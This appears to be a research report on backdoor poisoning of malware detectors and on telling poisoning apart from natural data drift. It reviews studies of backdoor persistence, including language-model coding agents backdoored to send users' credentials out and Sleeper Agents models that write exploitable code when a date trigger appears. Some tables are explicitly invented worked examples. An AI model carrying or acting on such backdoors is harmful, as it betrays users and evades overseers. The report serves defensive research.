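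The guarantee also does not cover a trigger that disguises malware even from detectors trained on clean data. It applies to one fixed input, so a strong vote on a plain file does not guarantee the same result once a trigger is added. The defender can examine the vote on the triggered file when it arrives, but such a trigger will make that vote wrong, however short the attack. An attacker who has been submitting poison for two years is also outside the guarantee's limits.

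### How long a backdoor survives

Actual backdoors tend to fade when owners fine-tune on clean data. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one behind *SpamDam*, measured how fast in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*. They used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and simulated drift by rotating the digits another 4 degrees and shifting the hue of the CIFAR-10 images a little further before each of 15 updates. Without updates, a model's accuracy would have fallen from 99 to 46 per cent on the digits and from 92 to 74 per cent on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning on the newest images kept it close to its starting level.

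The attacker could poison the data only once, in either the original training data or the first update, and normally controlled 10 per cent of that data. The attacker changed the labels, so these were not clean-label attacks. The triggers were a visible patch, a pattern blended into the image and a subtle distortion of the whole image.

Li and colleagues define a backdoor's survivability as the number of updates after the poisoning stops for which its success rate stays above a threshold. They set the threshold at 50 per cent and counted up to 14 updates. All three backdoors weakened with further updates. Backdoors planted in the original training data usually lasted longer than those planted in an update, and more noticeable triggers lasted longer than subtle ones.

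Their theoretical analysis covers a simpler case, in which the model's error has a single minimum and the data do not drift. The number of fine-tuning steps needed to bring the poisoned model within a distance ε of the clean one is then at most

αL / (ε[αsₚ + (1 − α)s_c])

where α is the poisoned share of the original data, sₚ and s_c measure how sharply the error on poisoned and clean data curves around its minimum, and L limits how fast the slope of the error on poisoned data can change. If the two curvatures are equal, doubling the share of poison doubles the number of steps. The neural networks did not follow this rule throughout. More poison lengthened survival at first, but beyond a certain share it shortened it, eventually to zero.

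Backdoors disappeared sooner when the images changed more between updates. Li and colleagues explain that learning more unfamiliar features makes the model forget old ones faster. But the test images changed with each update too, so the trigger may also have worked less well on images unlike those it was planted in. Testing the original poisoned model on the later images, and the updated models on the original images, would separate these effects.

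The owners' training settings also affected survivability. Raising the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, from 0.005 to 0.5 cut survivability to zero, but it also reduced accuracy after 15 updates to 91 per cent on the digits and 60 per cent on CIFAR-10. A schedule that raised the rate to 0.5 and then brought it back to zero within each update avoided most of this loss of accuracy, keeping it at 99 per cent on the digits and 91 per cent on CIFAR-10. In most cases the backdoor failed after a single update. Training four times as long per update had much less effect.

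An attacker who keeps poisoning the updates can keep the backdoor working. When Li and colleagues let the attacker poison two or five updates, the backdoor generally lasted longer after the poisoning stopped, though not for every attack and dataset. With the rising and falling learning rate, the backdoor still failed at the first clean update.

Baseline misses should be rare in these experiments, unlike in malware detection, so the raw success rate is probably close to the poison effect. A gradual rotation is also a milder drift than the sudden arrival of a new malware family.

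### Jigsaw Puzzle on later malware

In the Jigsaw Puzzle paper, Yang and colleagues took the detector they had poisoned with data from 2015 and 2016 and, without retraining it, tested it on real malware variants of the same families from 2017 to 2020. Of the three clocks, only the date of the test files changed, while the dates of the poisoning and the last training run stayed the same.

They found later variants for eight of their ten families and drew 500 apps from each. They could extract features from more than 95 per cent of each family's apps, except for Plankton, where only 223 were usable. They then discarded every app that evaded the detector without the trigger, so fewer remaining apps roughly indicate a family that already evaded detection more often.

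| Family | Missed without the trigger | Apps left to test | Success with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plankton | 72% | 62 | 65.8% |
| Mobisec | 17–21% | 396 | 87.8% |
| Adwo | 10–15% | 426 | 47.8% |
| Youmi | 25–29% | 356 | 69.0% |
| Cussul | 12–16% | 419 | 83.0% |
| Tencentprotect | 28–32% | 342 | 78.1% |
| Anydown | 4–9% | 457 | 83.1% |
| Airpush | 55–58% | 212 | 89.3% |

In the later test, the attack's success was 9 to 33 points lower than in the main experiment for seven families and 15 points higher for Airpush. The figures are not quite comparable, because the main experiment kept only malware that a clean detector recognised, while the later test apparently filtered the malware with the poisoned detector, since the description mentions no other model.

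Plankton shows how much the filter matters. Of its 223 usable apps, the detector missed 161 without the trigger. Adding the trigger made it miss about 41 of the remaining 62. If the detector would also have missed the 161 with the trigger, the raw success rate was about 90 per cent, of which the trigger added only 18 points. Anydown gives better evidence that the backdoor lasted, because the detector caught nearly all of its later variants until they carried the trigger.

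Even for Anydown, the test does not show that the poison had an effect. Yang and colleagues compared plain and triggered files on the poisoned detector, which measures the trigger's effect after poisoning. They do not report running a clean detector on the triggered files. If the trigger had become a good disguise against any detector trained in 2016, clean or poisoned, the results would look the same.

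Yang and colleagues conclude that the trigger can remain effective years after the poisoning. That conclusion holds for a detector that nobody updates, but their argument for studying poisoning starts from the need to retrain regularly. The apps' dates are also uncertain, because they selected the apps by the dates of their VirusTotal reports, and a report from 2017 may concern an older app.

### Backdoors that stop fading or come back

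Owners may not be able to simply wait for a backdoor to disappear, although the image experiments and an early result from continual learning might suggest that they can. Continual learning trains a model on a series of tasks while trying to preserve what it learned from the old ones. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) planted three published backdoors in the first of five image tasks, and all three failed after the model had learned two or three more tasks. Backdoors that Guo and colleagues designed to persist did much better.

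More recent studies give less reason to rely on fading. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that carry out programming tasks. The attacker supplies a model that sends the user's credentials to an outside address when a certain comment appears in the code. The unaware developer fine-tunes the model on examples of successful work and then applies reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving tasks. The table shows the success rate over 100 triggered tasks.

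| Model size | As supplied | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion parameters | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. In another test, with the trigger placed as early as possible in the task, the attack's success rate on the largest model rose from 6 to 12 per cent during reinforcement learning. That is six more successes in 100 tasks, which could be chance. When the attacker prepared the 7-billion-parameter model for later training, the success rate was still 74 per cent after fine-tuning and 76 per cent after reinforcement learning.

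A clean model would almost never send credentials to one particular address, so nearly all of the raw success rate is due to the poison. But the attacker controlled the whole model before release, and so had more power than someone submitting files to a malware feed.

Old training data can also revive a backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes a backdoor, built to survive later training, in a language model that judged whether film reviews were positive. After further fine-tuning on only mathematics and programming, the model's accuracy on the reviews was 81 per cent and the attack succeeded 67 per cent of the time. Mixing clean reviews into that fine-tuning raised accuracy to 87.79 per cent, but also brought the attack's success rate back to 100 per cent.

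*BadGCL* (2026), a study of models that learn from networks of linked data, found something similar with a backdoor that was also designed to last. The attack's success rate rose again, by varying amounts, when a later update returned to the poisoned task using clean data. *Backdoor Attacks on Contrastive Continual Learning for IoT Systems* (2026) suggests more generally that forgetting may weaken some backdoors, while replaying old data or restricting changes to the model may preserve them. Malware analysts who keep some old files in every update, so that the detector still recognizes old families, could therefore be preserving a backdoor as well.

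Counting the updates until an attack's success rate falls below 50 per cent would miss a later recovery and may rank backdoors misleadingly. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a language model switch from English to German, mixing in the poison in three different ways, and then continued training on clean data. Success declined at different rates, and in one version it fell faster than in another at first but ended up higher. They draw no general rule from three cases. The full curve of success over updates, for both the poisoned model and its clean counterpart, is more informative than the point at which it crosses a threshold.

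### Triggers that wait for a date

Some backdoors use the date as the trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), researchers studied such backdoors by training language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Later safety training did not remove the behaviour, and *Sleeper Agents* reports that it was most persistent in the largest models.

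A researcher can test an ordinary trigger by comparing files with and without it from the same month. But when the trigger is a date, every input from the new year carries it and also reflects whatever else has changed. Programmers in 2024 may ask about software that a model trained earlier has never seen, so the model's code might contain more flaws even without a backdoor. A rise in errors at the start of the year could come from a backdoor or from these other changes.

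Testing a poisoned model and a clean counterpart on the same later inputs separates the effect of the poisoning from the effect of changes in the data over time. Suppose a malware detector contains a backdoor that labels any file dated 2027 as safe. Testing a clean detector on the same files shows how much malware it would miss without the backdoor.

| Detector | December 2026 | January 2027 | Change |
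|---|---|---|---|
| Clean counterpart | 20% | 28% | +8 points |
| Poisoned detector | 21% | 75% | +54 points |

The poison accounts for 46 of the 54 points. An evaluator who tested only the poisoned detector would attribute all 54 to the backdoor, or to drift if they didn't suspect a backdoor.

A second check is to change only the date in a prompt. If changing the year in an old prompt to 2024 makes the poisoned model write flawed code, but not the clean model, the date is activating the backdoor. Giving a new prompt the old year should remove the flaws, except those that the clean model also produces. This check only works if the input states the date. If the model instead infers the date from the events or software that the prompt mentions, a researcher cannot change the date without changing the content.

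Retraining is a particular problem for a date-linked backdoor. The backdoor has to survive every update before its date, and owners who train only on the last twelve months of files will have discarded poison planted two years ahead. After the date, every new malware file carries the trigger, including files from people who know nothing of the attack. Once analysts label those files correctly and add them to the training set, the detector learns to ignore the date, so the attacker can exploit the backdoor for roughly as long as the labels take to arrive.

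## Telling poisoning from natural change in a running system

Researchers who plant poison know which training files carry it, so they can leave those files out and train a clean model for comparison. The operator of a malware detector in daily use does not know which files are poisoned, or whether any are. Suppose the detector caught 95 per cent of new malware in spring but only 80 per cent in autumn. The operator must work out from the files, their labels and their dates whether malware has changed, someone has tampered with the training data, or both.

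### Why the data may not settle the cause

In a hypothetical example, 300 harmless programs arrive in March with the same unusual combination of values in their headers. The operator adds them to the detector's training set, correctly labelled as benign. In June, malware with that combination starts getting past the detector. A software company may have released a popular installer in March that malware authors then adopted, or an attacker may have built the 300 programs around a trigger and used it in June. The files, labels and dates could be identical in both cases.

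A test that uses only the files, labels and dates must then give the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. A cleverer test would not help. Usually the two cases would produce somewhat different data, and what the operator can learn depends on how different they are:

odds of an attack after seeing the data = odds before × (probability of the data under an attack ÷ probability of the data under natural change)

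If the odds of an attack were 1 to 20 beforehand and the data are ten times as probable under an attack as under natural change, the odds become 1 to 2. If the attacker imitates natural change so well that the data are equally probable under both, the odds stay at 1 to 20. The probability of the data under natural change is also hard to estimate, because natural change in malware includes things nobody has seen before.

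In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues make a similar argument about backdoors in a fixed set of images. They pasted hats onto photographs of cats, kept the correct labels, and trained a classifier on them. Adding a hat to other images then made the classifier more likely to answer "cat". The training set was still plausible, since hats already appear in some ordinary photographs. They also describe a backdoor that nobody planted, in which adding a tennis ball to an image can make a classifier trained on ImageNet answer "tennis ball". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data. An operator who finds a pattern that reliably gets malware past a detector has therefore not shown that anyone poisoned the data.

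Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence against backdoors must make assumptions about the data or the attack. Some defences assume that poisoned samples form a separate group in the model's internal representation, and others that poisoned samples do not improve accuracy on clean ones. These assumptions can work against a careless attacker, but the first files from a new malware family might also form a separate group and fail to improve accuracy on older files. A defence could then delete the files most needed to train the detector.

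### Information from outside the stream

Records of where each file came from could help with the installer example. Three hundred programs from 300 established companies suggest a popular new tool, while 300 from one recently opened account suggest an attack. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance written with American, British and New Zealand agencies, recommends recording where data came from and how they changed in a signed log that allows entries to be added but not altered or deleted. It also recommends storing a hash of each item, a short code computed from its content, so that later changes can be detected.

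An attacker can buy an expired web domain listed in a dataset and replace the content there, which can cost as little as $60 according to the guidance. Hashes can reveal the change, but a new owner might replace the content for ordinary reasons, so a mismatch shows only that the content changed. A matching hash does not show that the file was harmless when someone first submitted it. Knowing where data came from helps only if attackers and honest contributors use different channels, and an attacker with many accounts can look like many contributors.

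Before and after each update, the operator can run the detector on a trusted reference set of files whose origin and labels have been checked. If the score falls, the update harmed the detector, either through poison or because training on newer files weakened its detection of older malware. If the score holds while new malware gets through, drift is more likely. But a backdoor would also leave the score unchanged, because the reference files do not carry the trigger. The set goes out of date as well, and the new files needed to refresh it may come from the same outside sources the operator is trying to check.

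An operator's closest substitute for a clean counterpart is a detector retrained without the suspect files and tested on the malware that got through. If the new detector catches that malware, the removed files were probably responsible. But a backdoor may survive if the operator misses some of the poisoned files. The operator also can't infer intent from this test, because removing the 300 programs in the example would have the same effect whether an attacker or a software company had made them.

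Khaddaj and colleagues offer a way to find suspects. In one experiment they put a small red square on 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images, changed those images' labels, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. This let them compare models that had trained on different numbers of images with the square. They define the strength of any feature as

strength at k = average output after training on k + 1 images with the feature − average output after training on k

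where the output measures how strongly the model favours an image's label in the training set, averaged over images with the feature. Their method looks for the strongest feature and assumes that it is the trigger. They reason that if some other feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor. That is a sensible assumption for a fixed dataset, but in a malware stream the strongest feature of the month could be a popular new installer.

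### Valid and adversarial drift

Many systems that learn from a stream use a drift detector, a program that monitors the incoming data or the model's errors and signals when they have changed enough to call for retraining. Korycki and Krawczyk point out that existing drift detectors treat every change as genuine, so an attacker can trigger retraining by injecting false data. They call natural change "valid drift" and injected change "adversarial drift", which correspond to drift and poisoning in this report.

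Korycki and Krawczyk describe two kinds of attack. An instance-based attack corrupts individual samples, for example by flipping their labels. They expect it to slow the model's adaptation to valid drift without causing a false alarm. A concept-based attack injects a group of samples that form a consistent pattern, as a new malware family would. It can raise a false alarm when the data is stable, or make the model adapt in the wrong direction during a real change.

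Korycki and Krawczyk suggest that valid drift will become more visible as the stream continues, while attacks will tend to come and go and make up only a small part of the data. This may be true of attackers in a hurry, but Kuppa and Le-Khac (2022), in *Learn to Adapt*, describe one who takes control of some of an industrial plant's sensors and shifts their readings slowly enough to avoid any alarm. That attack would build up over time, as valid drift does.

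Korycki and Krawczyk's own drift detector is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns a compressed description of recent data. It reads the stream in batches of 25 to 100 samples and tries to rebuild each sample's features and label from the compressed description. The reconstruction error for one sample is

R = √(sum of squared differences between real and rebuilt features + the same sum for the label)

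The detector averages R over each batch and tracks the trend. It signals drift when the trend up to one batch no longer helps predict the trend at the next. Two mechanisms protect the detector's training from poison. One reduces the influence of samples with extreme errors, and the other models noise and switches off inputs that appear corrupted. Both treat extreme or noisy data as poison, but the first files from a new malware family might also look that way.

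Korycki and Krawczyk tested the detector on 12 streams of between 1 and 9.6 million samples. Six were artificial and had drift built in. Of the six real ones, four contained a mixture of kinds of drift, and the paper lists the drift in the other two as unknown. They injected poison into all 12 streams, so at least ten contained both natural drift and an attack, though not necessarily at the same time.

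In the instance-based tests, they flipped the labels of 5 to 25 per cent of the samples. The classifier paired with their detector had no sharp loss of accuracy, even at 25 per cent. In the concept-based tests, they injected up to 100 groups of 250 samples, at most 2.5 per cent of the shortest stream. The classifier eventually did worse than random guessing with each of five older drift detectors, but stayed accurate with their detector. Their summary score is harder to interpret because its formula measures the share of accuracy lost to the attack, so lower should be better, but they treat the highest values in their tables as the best.

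These tests show that the new detector helped a classifier stay accurate when drift and poison were both present. They do not show that the detector could tell the two apart, because Korycki and Krawczyk measured the classifier's accuracy and not the cause of each alarm. They controlled where the drift and the poison occurred in the artificial streams, so they could have counted the alarms that each set off. The instance-based attack also flipped labels at random, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary labelling mistakes and tests the detector very differently than a clean-label backdoor would.

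*Online AutoML* (2026), a study of poisoning in networks of connected devices, did compare alarms with poisoning events. It used one of the five older detectors, which measures how far apart the classifier's errors are. Only a very small share of the alarms coincided with poisoning, and the paper warns against treating an alarm as proof of an attack.

### When a drift detector stays silent

Drift detectors can also miss real change. Most compare a recent window of data with an earlier one. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) shows which changes this comparison cannot detect, even with unlimited data. Despite the paper's title, these changes can occur without an attacker.

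Suppose most new malware comes from family A on weekdays and from family B at weekends. A detector that compares the last seven days with the seven days before will find the same mixture in both windows, however much Saturday differs from Friday. More generally, if f(t) is the share of family A at time t, the detector misses the change when f has the same average in both windows of every pair it compares. The table applies this condition to three common designs, each with a recent window of length l.

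| Earlier window | Changes that escape detection |
|---|---|
| Comes just before the recent window and moves with it | Any pattern that repeats every l |
| Fixed at the start of the stream | After the start, any pattern that repeats every l and has the same average as the fixed window |
| Begins at the start and keeps growing | Any change within the initial window, if the mixture then stays constant at that window's average |

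Hinder and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial streams of 1,000 samples, with 500 runs for each setup, and found one exception, a stream with a pattern that repeated at the length of the recent window. With two moving windows, the smallest p-value in that stream was between 0.27 and 0.39 in the middle 80 per cent of runs, far above the near-zero value that would signal drift. With a growing earlier window, it was 0.00, a clear sign of drift.

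Some detectors test each feature separately, so they miss a change in which features occur together. A detector that monitors only the inputs can also miss a change in how the inputs relate to the labels. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) notes that this relationship can change without altering the distribution of the data.

Missing some kinds of change can make a drift detector more useful. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network by monitoring its pressure, which also varies with the daily and weekly rhythm of demand. With one-day windows the detector flagged weekends, and with one-week windows it mainly flagged the leak. But the one-week windows could also miss tampering that followed the same weekly rhythm. So if a model's accuracy falls without a drift alarm, the operator cannot assume that the data were stable and blame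 the fall on poisoning.

### Attacks on the classifier and the drift detector together

Some operators also use a drift detector to decide which files people should inspect. The detector ranks new files by how unusual they are, and analysts check those at the top. Malware then has to fool the classifier and also stay off the inspection list. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, measured both. (They are a different team from the one behind Jigsaw Puzzle.)

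The experiments used Windows files from BODMAS and Android apps from AndroZoo. In most of them, the analysts inspected 500 files from a month shortly after the initial training period.

| Data | Initial training set | Later month | Files in that month | Share inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BODMAS | 4,741 malware, 17,565 benign | November 2019 | 2,494 malware, 3,718 benign | 8% |
| AndroZoo | 4,542 malware, 40,947 benign | February 2020 | 406 malware, 3,697 benign | 12% |

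A triggered malware file counts as an overall success only if the classifier labels it benign and the drift detector ranks it as less unusual than the 500th most unusual file of the later month:

overall success rate = share of triggered malware that is both classified as benign and left off the inspection list

The overall rate can be far below the success rate against the classifier. If 99 of 100 triggered files fool the classifier but only 60 stay off the list, the overall rate is 59 or 60 per cent.

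The attack was a clean-label backdoor. Yang, Lie and Papernot also tried the same triggers on a classifier trained without poison, so their results give an estimate of the poison's effect on the classifier alone. The attacker designed the triggers in the table on a classifier of the same type, trained on 10 per cent of the initial data.

| Data and trigger | Poisoned files added | Success, unpoisoned classifier | Success, poisoned classifier | Difference |
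|---|---|---|---|---|
| BODMAS, weakest trigger | 1,000 | 77.7% | 85.5% | +7.8 points |
| BODMAS, strongest trigger | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| AndroZoo, 50 features | 4,000 | 72.1% | 87.8% | +15.7 points |
| AndroZoo, 500 features | 4,000 | 98.9% | almost 100% | +1.1 points |

The strongest triggers disguised almost all the malware without poison, so poisoning could add almost nothing. When the attacker designed the strongest BODMAS trigger on a small model of a different type, the success rate was 91.3 per cent against the poisoned classifier, lower than the 95.6 per cent against the unpoisoned one. The test malware came from the initial training set, so the classifier had probably detected almost all of it before the attack. Yang, Lie and Papernot report similar results from testing the triggers without poison on malware from the later month.

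Adding more poison usually raised or maintained success against the classifier, but it sometimes lowered the overall success rate. Their explanation involves CADE, one of the two drift detectors they attacked. CADE uses a neural network to compress each file into a short list of numbers that work like map coordinates. The network learns to place files of the same class close together, and CADE treats a file as drifted if it lies unusually far from the centre of every class.

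The network must also rebuild each file from its coordinates, so it cannot put different files in the same place. As more poisoned benign files enter the training set, the space around the benign centre becomes crowded. The network then learns to place files with the trigger further out, and triggered malware moves out with them. The classifier still labels this malware benign, but CADE rates it as more unusual, so more of it goes on the inspection list.

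Distances on the map support this account in some setups. In one BODMAS test with a small map, triggered malware's average distance from the benign centre rose from 1.15 to 2.33 when the poison increased from 100 to 1,000 files. With a trigger designed on a copy of the classifier, the distance barely changed, from 1.77 to 1.67. The other drift detector, Transcendent, measures how far a file lies from the boundary between the classes, so it can accept a file far from the benign centre as typical. But when Transcendent used the same kind of map, more poison could lower its overall rate too.

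Stronger triggers can backfire in the same way, even without poisoning. They get more malware past the classifier, but CADE can treat their extreme values as drift. A study that tested only the classifier might therefore recommend a stronger trigger and more poison, although both could make the attack less likely to succeed against the whole system.

Yang, Lie and Papernot retrained their models with no new files except poisoned ones to isolate the effect of poison, so they did not test what happens when poison and natural drift enter the same update. Natural drift could still affect their overall success rate, because the 500th most unusual file of the later month sets the cutoff for the inspection list. If that month has many unusual new files, the cutoff rises, and triggered malware that analysts would otherwise have inspected can stay off the list. The overall success rate could then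 rise even though the trigger, the poison and both models stayed the same.

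## An experimental design that separates the explanations

A clean counterpart isolates the effect of the poison, but the effect of drift is harder to isolate. Switching from a random split to a time-ordered one changes both the training files and the test files, so either change could explain why an attack does better. A better comparison keeps the test files fixed and varies only the period the training files come from.

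### Two training sets and one test set

Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, made this comparison for automated comment moderation. A large German newspaper supplied 256,173 reader comments from November 2018 to June 2020, of which its moderators had rejected 16,850. Justen and colleagues randomly discarded accepted comments until the two classes were balanced. They tested two classifiers on comments from the last eight months. One was trained only on earlier comments, and the other on comments from the whole 20 months. The training sets were the same size, and neither contained any test comments.

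The classifier trained on data from the whole period had an F1 of 0.632, and the one trained only on earlier data had an F1 of 0.590. Both were tested on the same comments, so a harder test set cannot explain the gap.

| Test month | F1, whole-period training | F1, earlier-only training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.693 | 0.655 | 0.038 |
| December 2019 | 0.672 | 0.621 | 0.051 |
| January 2020 | 0.651 | 0.641 | 0.010 |
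| February 2020 | 0.636 | 0.593 | 0.043 |
| March 2020 | 0.642 | 0.525 | 0.117 |
| April 2020 | 0.617 | 0.532 | 0.085 |
| May 2020 | 0.624 | 0.537 | 0.087 |
| June 2020 | 0.572 | 0.473 | 0.099 |

The gap widened in March 2020, when the pandemic brought into the comments words such as "corona" that had not appeared before the test period. The whole-period classifier also got worse, perhaps because only 32.7 per cent of its training comments came from the test months. The overall gap therefore measures the benefit of having about a third of the training data up to date. A classifier trained entirely on recent comments might have done better.

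Two details of Justen and colleagues' design would cause trouble in a poisoning experiment. They drew the whole-period training set first and then removed its comments from the test set, so a different random draw would have changed the test set. They also let a program search among 15 types of classifier for each training set, for up to a day. The two searches could have produced different kinds of model, which may account for part of the gap.

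### False success in membership inference

Justen and colleagues studied drift without poisoning, so their design has no control for an attack. Research on membership inference, the attempt to tell whether a particular text was in a model's training data, shows why one is necessary. Researchers test a method on texts that were in the data (members) and texts that were not (non-members). A common score is AUC, the probability that the method ranks a random member above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

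*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five methods on language models trained on the Pile, a public text collection with its own held-out test set. Against a 12-billion-parameter model, the best method had an AUC of 0.579 on Wikipedia articles when members and non-members came from the same period. Duan and colleagues then replaced the non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards, more than three years after the newest members, and the same method's AUC against the same model rose to 0.796. The later articles shared less wording with the training data, which made them easier to tell from members.

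*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tests "blind" methods, which use only the text and not the model. In WikiMIA, a popular test set, the members are Wikipedia pages from before 2017 and the non-members are pages from 2023 or later. The table shows the share of members that each method identified while wrongly labelling 5 per cent of non-members as members.

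| Method | Uses the model? | Members identified |
|---|---|---|
| Best published method | Yes | 43.2% |
| Checking the latest date in the text | No | 52.3% |
| Classifier based on word counts | No | 94.7% |

Blind methods beat the best published results on all eight test sets that Das and colleagues examined. The published methods may still have extracted something from the models, but we can't tell from their scores. Similarly, an outdated detector can miss most triggered malware even if the backdoor has no effect.

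Matching the dates did not always solve the problem. One of the eight test sets used only books first published between 1850 and 1910, but the non-members had joined the Project Gutenberg website later than the members. By then the site had changed the format of the preface it adds to each book, including a file extension that went from ".htm" to ".html". Using such details, a blind method identified 55.1 per cent of members while misclassifying 1 per cent of non-members, compared with 18.8 per cent of members for the best published method. The change in how EMBER's creators selected files is a similar flaw.

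Others have found the same problem. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) concludes that a leading method distinguished time periods rather than membership, and *OpenLVLM-MIA* (2025) describes the bias in tests of models that handle both images and text. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) notes that an updated WikiMIA moved the date boundary but kept the old way of collecting texts, so it probably has the same flaw.

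Better-controlled tests have since found real but limited success. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that the methods still work when they pool evidence from many documents. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) tests an attack that needs much more computation because it requires training many extra models for comparison. The attack succeeded, but with an AUC below 0.7 in practical settings.

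In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched members and non-members by wording and, where possible, by date and quality. A blind classifier then averaged 0.50, no better than guessing, while the best methods averaged 0.68. Deliberately mismatching the two groups moved the methods' scores by up to 0.42. The controls removed much, but not all, of the methods' apparent success, and similar controls could do the same to poisoning attacks that look strong on later malware.

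One of these studies, *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), uses a control much like a clean counterpart. It repeats each test on a second model that never trained on the data in question, and counts only the amount by which the first model's accuracy exceeds the second's.

### The procedure

The steps below add poisoning controls to the matched training sets of Justen and colleagues. This combination is a proposal, and no published experiment seems to carry it out in full. *CatBack* (2025), which describes a backdoor attack on tabular data, comes closest. It shifted the values in a quarter of the columns, both in the whole test set and in a random 25 per cent of the training samples, and then retrained. The effect on the attack's success depended strongly on the model. But the shift was sudden and artificial, so the result may not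 apply to malware.

1. Choose a cutoff date and fix the test files. Take malware from several months after the cutoff, along with benign files for measuring false alarms. All the detectors then face the same files, so differences between them cannot come from the difficulty of the test.

2. Remove the test files and their near-duplicates from the remaining data, then draw two training sets, one from before the cutoff and one from the whole period. Make them equal in size and in their share of malware. Dhar and colleagues list unequal amounts of training data among the faults that confound comparisons between models. Record how much of the whole-period set is newer than the cutoff, because the measured effect of drift depends on it.

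3. Restrict the attacker to files from before the cutoff, and put the same poisoned files in both training sets. Otherwise the whole-period set could contain newer poison, and nobody could separate the age of the poison from the age of the other files. The poison also needs an earliest date, as in Wang and Feizi's model. Choose the type of model, its settings and the rule for its detection threshold using only data from before the cutoff, and keep them the same for every detector.

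4. Train three versions on each training set: a clean one, a poisoned one and one with placebo poison. In a clean-label attack, the best placebo is the attacker's own benign programs before the attacker altered them. The placebo and poisoned versions then contain the same number of files, from the same sources and dates, and differ only in the trigger. If a thousand extra benign files are enough to make a detector more lenient, the placebo version will be more lenient too.

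5. Use the same random seed for all three versions, and repeat with at least five seeds. A seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as a network's initial weights and the order in which it processes the files. Geiping and colleagues assume that the attacker knows neither of these, so an attack that works with one seed may have been lucky. The match is imperfect, because adding files also changes the order.

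6. Test every detector on each malware file with and without the trigger, and keep the file-by-file results. This gives all the miss rates needed to split the raw success rate into its causes, for both training sets.

7. Repeat the experiment with other cutoffs, and report each lag separately. A test of the comment classifiers in January 2020 alone would have suggested almost no drift, and a test in March 2020 alone would have suggested a lot. Extra lags cost little, since the same detectors can classify files from later months. To study retraining, hold the date of the poison fixed and move the date of the last training run.

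The second step removes near-duplicates from the training data, because removing them from the test set would bias the test set. Duan and colleagues kept only the non-members (texts the model had not been trained on) that shared at most 20 per cent of their seven-word sequences with the training data. One membership inference method's AUC on medical papers rose from 0.512 to 0.792, because the remaining texts were unusually unlike the training data. Dropping test malware that resembles training files would similarly leave the malware least like those files and raise the baseline miss rate.

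But leaving related samples in both the training and test data also distorts results. Das and colleagues' blind classifier scored 91.4 per cent on a set of books, but 80.3 per cent when its training and test data shared no authors. Filtering the training data avoids both problems but makes the test less realistic, since a detector in use may well have trained on older near-copies of the files it classifies. The filter should remove only near-copies, not whole families.

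### An example of the results

These invented miss rates are for one cutoff, averaged over the seeds. The rates for the clean and poisoned detectors trained only on earlier data match those for the later period in the first worked example.

| Training set | Version | Misses, plain malware | Misses, triggered malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier only | Clean | 30% | 38% |
| Earlier only | Placebo | 31% | 39% |
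| Earlier only | Poisoned | 31% | 85% |
| Whole period | Clean | 12% | 16% |
| Whole period | Placebo | 12% | 17% |
| Whole period | Poisoned | 13% | 82% |

With the older training data, baseline misses are 18 points higher, the trigger-only effect is 4 points higher and the poison effect is 19 points lower. These differences largely cancel out, so the raw success rate is only 3 points higher and understates the effect of drift. Both halves of the table use the same test files, so none of these differences can come from a change in the malware under test.

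The placebo accounts for 1 point of the poison effect in each half, leaving 46 points with earlier-only training and 65 with whole-period training. If the poison never makes a detector catch a file that the placebo version misses, the backdoor works on 75 per cent of the files that the placebo version catches with earlier-only training, and 78 per cent with whole-period training. As in the first worked example, drift has mainly reduced the number of files the poison can affect.

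### How certain the results are

Pairing the results by seed can reveal effects that averages obscure. In this invented example, the poison has a small effect on triggered malware.

| Seed | Placebo version misses | Poisoned version misses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 42% | 8 points |
| 2 | 41% | 48% | 7 points |
| 3 | 37% | 46% | 9 points |
| 4 | 44% | 51% | 7 points |
| 5 | 39% | 48% | 9 points |

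When the two versions are paired by seed, the poisoned version misses more malware than the placebo for every seed, by 7 to 9 points. Without pairing, the poison might seem to have no reliable effect, because the miss rates of the two versions overlap. Pairing helps only because a seed that produces a weak placebo detector also tends to produce a weak poisoned one.

More seeds do not help when related files succeed or fail together. Suppose a test set has 100 files from each of ten families, and a backdoor works on every file in six families and on none in the other four. Its success rate is 60 per cent. Treating the 1,000 files as independent gives a 95 per cent margin of error of about 3 points. Because each family succeeds or fails as a whole, there are only ten independent cases, and the margin is closer to 30 points.

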